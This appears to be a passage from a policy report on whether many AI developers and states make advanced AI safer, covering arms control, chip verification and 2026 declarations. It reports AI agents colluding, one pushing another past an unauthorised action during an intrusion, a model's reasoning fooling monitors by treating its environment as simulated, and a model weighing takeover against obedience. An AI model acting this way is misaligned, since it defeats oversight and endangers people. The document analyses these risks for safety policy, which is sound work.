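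Extra developers may reduce risk as well as add to it, because their AI systems might limit the harm from one that is misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with what people want. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humanity would probably be safer with many superintelligent systems than with one. They imagine that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. Humanity would then have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome if a single system were dominant. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would be aligned, and people might be able to form coalitions with others, much as small states do.

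Whether this works depends on how many aligned systems people need. The table compares one system with ten independent ones.

| People are safe if | One system, 10% aligned | Ten systems, 10% aligned | One system, 90% aligned | Ten systems, 90% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is aligned | 10% | 65% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| At least half are aligned | 10% | 0.2% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| All are aligned | 10% | Almost 0% | 90% | 35% |

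The top row applies to threats that one good defender can stop, and the bottom row applies to cases like Hirshleifer's island. If a single misaligned system could release a deadly virus that the others could not contain, more systems would make people less safe. If power depended on a balance of resources, the middle row would fit better, and more systems would help only when most of them were aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that people could become "civilian casualties" of long wars between AI systems, and that frequent conflict could reverse their conclusion.

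Rival AI systems might also discourage an AI from trying to take over. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a steady reward until humans shut it down. If the AI faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown each period and values a reward next period at 99 per cent of the same reward now, continued obedience is worth about 50 periods' reward. A successful takeover is worth about 99, minus its cost, so the AI gains from takeover if that cost is below about 49 periods' reward. Other AI systems could raise the cost by defending people, or lower it by joining in. Saklakov mentions both possibilities but has no formal results for more than one AI system.

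The Hugging Face incident is some evidence for collusion. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks, yet they shared discoveries and divided up work, and some began to pursue the group's aims instead of their own. When one agent paused because it recognised that an action was unauthorised, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. But the agents also got in each other's way. Most were copies of one model and all came from one company, so they might have had more in common than systems from rival developers would. For the same reason, a million copies of one open model may offer much less protection than ten different models.

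One AI can also mislead another that is meant to monitor it. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its past incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the most serious one, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

Separate organisations did provide a check in 2026. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate, and outside researchers then examined the agents' behaviour. If one organisation had owned all the advanced AI and the computers it attacked, nobody outside it could have done either.

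### How competition could push people aside

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, doubts that a balance among AI systems would protect people. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells a story in which companies hand more of their management to AI because those that do so grow faster. The companies trade mainly with one another, and their human directors can no longer tell whether the business still serves anyone. Competitors replace any company that slows down. Eventually, industry uses up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinkable water.

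No system in this story has to plot against humanity. Critch calls the cause a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that the outcome does not depend on which companies or machines take part. If regulators fixed one company, another would do the same thing in its place. Checks between AI systems would not help either, because each system is only keeping up with the rest.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that the systems in such stories have failed their owners. He argued that an AI that served a shareholder well would explain where the economy was heading and help people agree on a way to stop it. This reply is strong where owners can make enforceable agreements, but weaker between hostile states, since each might understand the danger and still fear that the other would not slow down.

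*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument from companies to whole societies. Governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, people would lose much of their influence, even if they could still legally vote and own property. Losing influence in one area would worsen the losses in others. For instance, a government that drew its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens who wanted to restrain those companies.

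Competition among many holders would strengthen the pressure to hand decisions to AI, because a country that kept slower human decision-makers in charge might fall behind one that did not. A sole holder could wait without that risk. But it would need its own citizens just as little, and they would have no other country of comparable power to turn to.

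## What could make a world of many holders more stable?

Rival governments can hardly agree on how to keep people in charge of AI while each fears an attack by the others. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs arrangements that leave people with real influence and enough stability among competing powers to build those arrangements. Proposals for stability address different dangers, and each has a weakness.

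| Approach | Main danger | How it would work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | Preventive war | A leader makes it costly or impossible to crush its rivals | The leader's power or intentions change |
| Resilience | Attack, misuse and accidents | Defenders limit the harm an attack can do | Attackers find something nobody protected |
| Limits on spread | Misuse by small groups | Governments control chips and dangerous models | One developer publishes anyway |
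| Marking military AI | Secret arms programmes | Leading states and firms set common standards | A member hides an unmarked system |
| Verification | Cheating | Chips give evidence of how their owners use them | Unregistered chips escape the checks |
| Supervised sharing | Fear of a monopoly, and misuse | Others use a model without getting its weights | The owner keeps the most useful abilities for itself |

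### Can a leader prove that it will hold back?

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. They doubt that any promise would fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States could crush it and wanted to. But a real rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would use the advantage to crush its rivals.

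Suppose a rival rates the harm of losing its independence at 100 and the harm of a preventive war at 40. The rival gains by attacking only if it puts the chance of losing its independence above 40 per cent. If it gives each of the three conditions an 80 per cent chance, the combined chance is 51 per cent and it attacks. If American reassurance lowers only the third chance to 60 per cent, the combined chance falls to 38 per cent and the rival waits.

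A leader can reassure a rival by accepting a loss. It ties its hands when it arranges to be penalized for breaking its promise, for instance by staking its reputation on a public pledge. A sunk cost is a loss it takes immediately, whatever it does later. The table shows how each affects an aggressive leader that would gain 100 by dominating its rivals.

| Arrangement | Leader's payoff if it dominates | Leader's payoff if it holds back |
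|---|---|---|
| No signal | 100 | 0 |
| Sunk cost of 30 | 70 | −30 |
| Penalty of 30 for breaking the promise | 70 | 0 |
| Penalty of 120 for breaking the promise | −20 | 0 |

The sunk cost doesn't change the leader's gain from dominating, which is still 100. An aggressive leader would gladly accept it to hold off a preventive war until its AI was ready. In Patell and Guest's basic model, a penalty works only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination, which could be enormous.

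The "power shift" problem makes this harder, because a penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a country once AI has made it much richer and stronger. Its voters might not mind a broken promise to an enemy, and other countries might no longer be able to punish it.

Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift" problem. The United States agreed in 2015 to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme, but left the agreement in 2018 under a new president. Iran's leaders could have judged the first president's intentions correctly and still been wrong about American policy three years later.

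A "foreclosure guarantee" would avoid both problems by making domination impossible. The United States could, for example, build only AI systems that cannot design decisive new weapons, or that refuse to do so whoever asks. But nobody knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and a rival would also need to be sure that the United States was not hiding another system. Even an AI that did only peaceful research might make a discovery that led to such a weapon, or help to build a successor without these limits.

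Patell and Guest also suggest a form of escrow. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips. Chips work better than money here because their owner can go on using them and never needs them back. No American government would probably accept this today. Milder steps include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike.

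These promises should be easier to believe when there are several holders. A leader gains less from a betrayal if other countries can resist it, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it. The leader also has to keep dealing with countries that could punish it later.

### Making an attack less worthwhile

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack on a country's AI industry into denial, punishment and inducement. Denial means making an attack likely to fail. A country can hide, harden or duplicate its data centres, but it has to pay in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Denial is also less effective against cheap attacks. If delaying a rival's project is worth $10 billion to a government and a cyberattack costs $10 million, the attack is worth trying even with a one in 500 chance of success.

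Punishment costs little extra for a country that already has strong armed forces, but it may not deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden. A threat to retaliate in kind won't always work either, because a country that is losing the race might be happy to sacrifice its own data centres to destroy better ones. Inducements, such as shared technology, work best when the benefits continue only as long as the other side behaves well.

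These methods can conflict. Protecting data centres well will not reassure a rival that wants to be able to stop a dangerous project, and sharing technology may make the recipient better at attacking. Mueller therefore favours measures that help with one aim without harming the others, such as better tools for tracing attacks. Spare capacity is another, because backup computers and power supplies don't threaten anyone.

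Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes an alternative to MAIM that combines several of these ideas. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch China's progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its whole society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

This plan depends on AI improving in many small, uneven steps. If one country's systems leapt ahead, its rival might not feel bound by a promise it made in calmer conditions. If both countries insist on never falling behind, they may end up in a race neither wanted.

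In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy for the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the AI race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. A government that can survive a surprise has less reason to attack on uncertain evidence. However, an adversary might mistake some of these countermeasures for preparations for war.

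If Jackson is right that coping well with accidents gives a country a competitive advantage, governments also have a selfish reason to invest in resilience, even without a treaty.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

Resilience takes time to build. In 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide spread. She argued that governments should use this period to prepare their defences, because they could not expect to prevent the spread permanently.

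For cyber capabilities, the buffer was about six to seven months in late 2026, but biological defences would need longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists developed at record speed, took about eleven months to reach the public. If the buffer for biological weapons were also six to seven months, people would be without a vaccine for at least four months after it ended, even if work on the vaccine began on the buffer's first day.

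Delay helps only if defenders use it. A company that keeps a dangerous model to itself for six months does little for public safety unless it lets software maintainers and vaccine researchers work with the model during that time.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities from small groups

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, think that some capabilities should never reach the public. They would use the threat of sabotage to restrain states, and nonproliferation to stop terrorists, who may not care about threats.

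One proposal is to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence to export them, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they belonged. A chip could also estimate its location by timing signals from several known places, and shut itself down if a smuggler took it abroad.

Chip controls are poorly suited to preventing terrorism, however, because a single server can run a strong model once its weights are public. They do more to limit how many copies a state can run. In late 2026, the best open models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind the leading models, yet China had about a seventh of America's AI computing power. This suggests that American controls have held back the scale of Chinese AI more than its quality.

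Restricting access to model weights would do more against small groups. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement not to publish any model with the skills of an expert virologist. They also want companies to secure their models against terrorists but not to attempt security that could keep out a superpower's spies, which would take years and drive away foreign researchers. That level of security could suit a world with a few holders, because great powers that can steal each other's models have less reason to fear a monopoly. But the agreement would work only if every capable developer kept to it, because one published model would permanently defeat its purpose.

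### Why ordinary arms control fits AI badly

Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft. But Vaynman and Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that inspectors could not tell whether a data centre was doing military work without examining its algorithms, data and uses, which could expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this problem the "dead zone" for arms control.

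One proposal is to make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed space rockets and long-range missiles in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had put missiles in remote underground silos and kept space rockets above ground, so observers could easily tell the two apart. Governments could similarly require military AI to run on separate hardware, carry a digital watermark, or record its reasoning in a form that people could check.

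A cartel of leading states and companies would set these standards and share military AI only with countries that followed them. Companies have accepted such schemes before. American chemical firms took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year. AI companies might likewise join to win government contracts and keep access to foreign markets.

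The cartel addresses the fear that a rival is hiding weapons behind civilian work, but a country could still leave the watermark off a secret system. Vaynman and Volpe think members would have too much reason to cheat if a secret advantage could be large or long-lasting, or if the first state to reach AGI could eliminate its adversaries. The cartel would therefore work best where the danger of preventive war is already fairly low.

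Any cartel also leaves some countries outside. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which Vaynman and Volpe use as a model, barred India from sensitive technology until 2008, but India still built a nuclear arsenal.

### What chips could prove

Arms control would be easier if a data centre could prove one narrow fact without revealing anything else. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a secure processor. The processor could report on how the owner uses the chip, or block uses that break agreed rules. Some claims would be much easier to prove than others.

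| Claim | Prospects |
|---|---|
| A data centre is running only small AI workloads | Good, if engineers develop checks that protect private data |
| A training run used no more than an agreed amount of computing | Relatively good |
| A model's capabilities are below an agreed level | Poor, because developers could try to fool the tests |
| A military drone can act only in defence | Very speculative |
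| A country has no secret AI project | Impossible with chips alone; it also takes supply-chain tracking and spies |

Even under a limit on computing, the balance of power could shift, since a country with better algorithms could do more with the same amount. Military uses are especially hard to police. A chip may not even be able to detect that it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

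Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had sabotaged the devices. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors examined one in every 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch with 1,000 compromised devices. By the same formula, the chance is more than 99 per cent for 5,000 compromised devices but only 0.1 per cent for one. Inspectors would therefore probably find a secret training project, which needs many devices, but they would probably miss a thief who compromised only one, which may be enough to extract a model's weights.

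Engineers have built some of the parts. Nvidia's H100 chips already have security features that protect customers' data, and Aarne and Petrie say open-source projects could supply components, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for secure hardware and seL4 for secure software. The complete system was still a proposal when they wrote in April 2025. In February 2026, Patell and Guest cited an estimate that the technology might take "several years" to develop.

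Rivals would also need to trust the design, because a hidden flaw might let one bloc switch off the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor, and that the device could lock itself if the two processors disagreed.

### Sharing access without handing over the model

Measures against misuse can revive the fear of a monopoly. If the United States and its allies kept their best models and chips to themselves, fewer criminals could use them, but China and Russia would have more reason to fear domination. If they published the models instead, that fear would ease, but they could never take the models back from people who misused them.

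Leaders and followers also want different guarantees. Aarne and Petrie expect a leader to prefer promising to respect other countries' sovereignty, because it could then keep its technological lead. A follower would rather have a guarantee that the lead will stay small, because by the time the leader invents something threatening, the follower may be too weak to object.

Supervised access could ease some of these conflicts. In what Aarne and Petrie call "controlled deployment", the owner of a model would let it run on secure chips in another country. The recipient could use the model in private, and the owner could not take it away. But the recipient could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. A government that fears losing access in a dispute would be much better off with this arrangement than renting a model from a foreign company.

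In the earlier example of 10 million people able to use a terrible weapon, safeguards that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would cut the chance of a successful attack from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. Attackers could keep trying, however, and supervised access offers less protection once they can switch to an open model with the same dangerous capabilities and no safeguards.

It also reassures governments less than full possession would. A country that fears an attack wants help with weapons and military planning. The safeguards might block that help, while the owner could run its own copy without them. A recipient with a tenth as many chips as the owner could still run only a tenth as many copies.

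Aarne and Petrie discuss two more ambitious ways to preserve a balance. The first is to give each bloc the ability to disable much of the other's AI computing. A follower could use this ability to bargain for a slower pace or a share of the leader's technology, much as it might under MAIM but without bombs. In a crisis, though, a country might switch off its rival's chips as the first move in a war. The second is a joint international project that would do all the most advanced AI development and give its members access to the results. Members would not have to race each other, but whoever controlled the project would become the sole holder.

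A leader could also keep its model to itself and share what the model produces. Patell and Guest note that adversaries would have more to gain from American AI if it helped eradicate diseases. Sharing medicines adds little risk of misuse, but it does not protect a country from invasion.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

By December 2026, governments had issued several declarations on advanced AI but had not reached a binding global agreement on its risks. On September 21, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

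France announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway also signed it (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*), as did ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The companies promised to have ways to shut their systems down (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Signers also agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement lacked teeth.

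The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Epoch AI estimates that the two countries together have about 82 per cent of the world's AI computing power, although several of the American companies that use it did sign.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) states that its signers want advanced AI to be both secure and "widely available to all". Without common limits on risk, each signer must still decide alone when a model is too dangerous to release.

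On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The United States and China belong to the G20.
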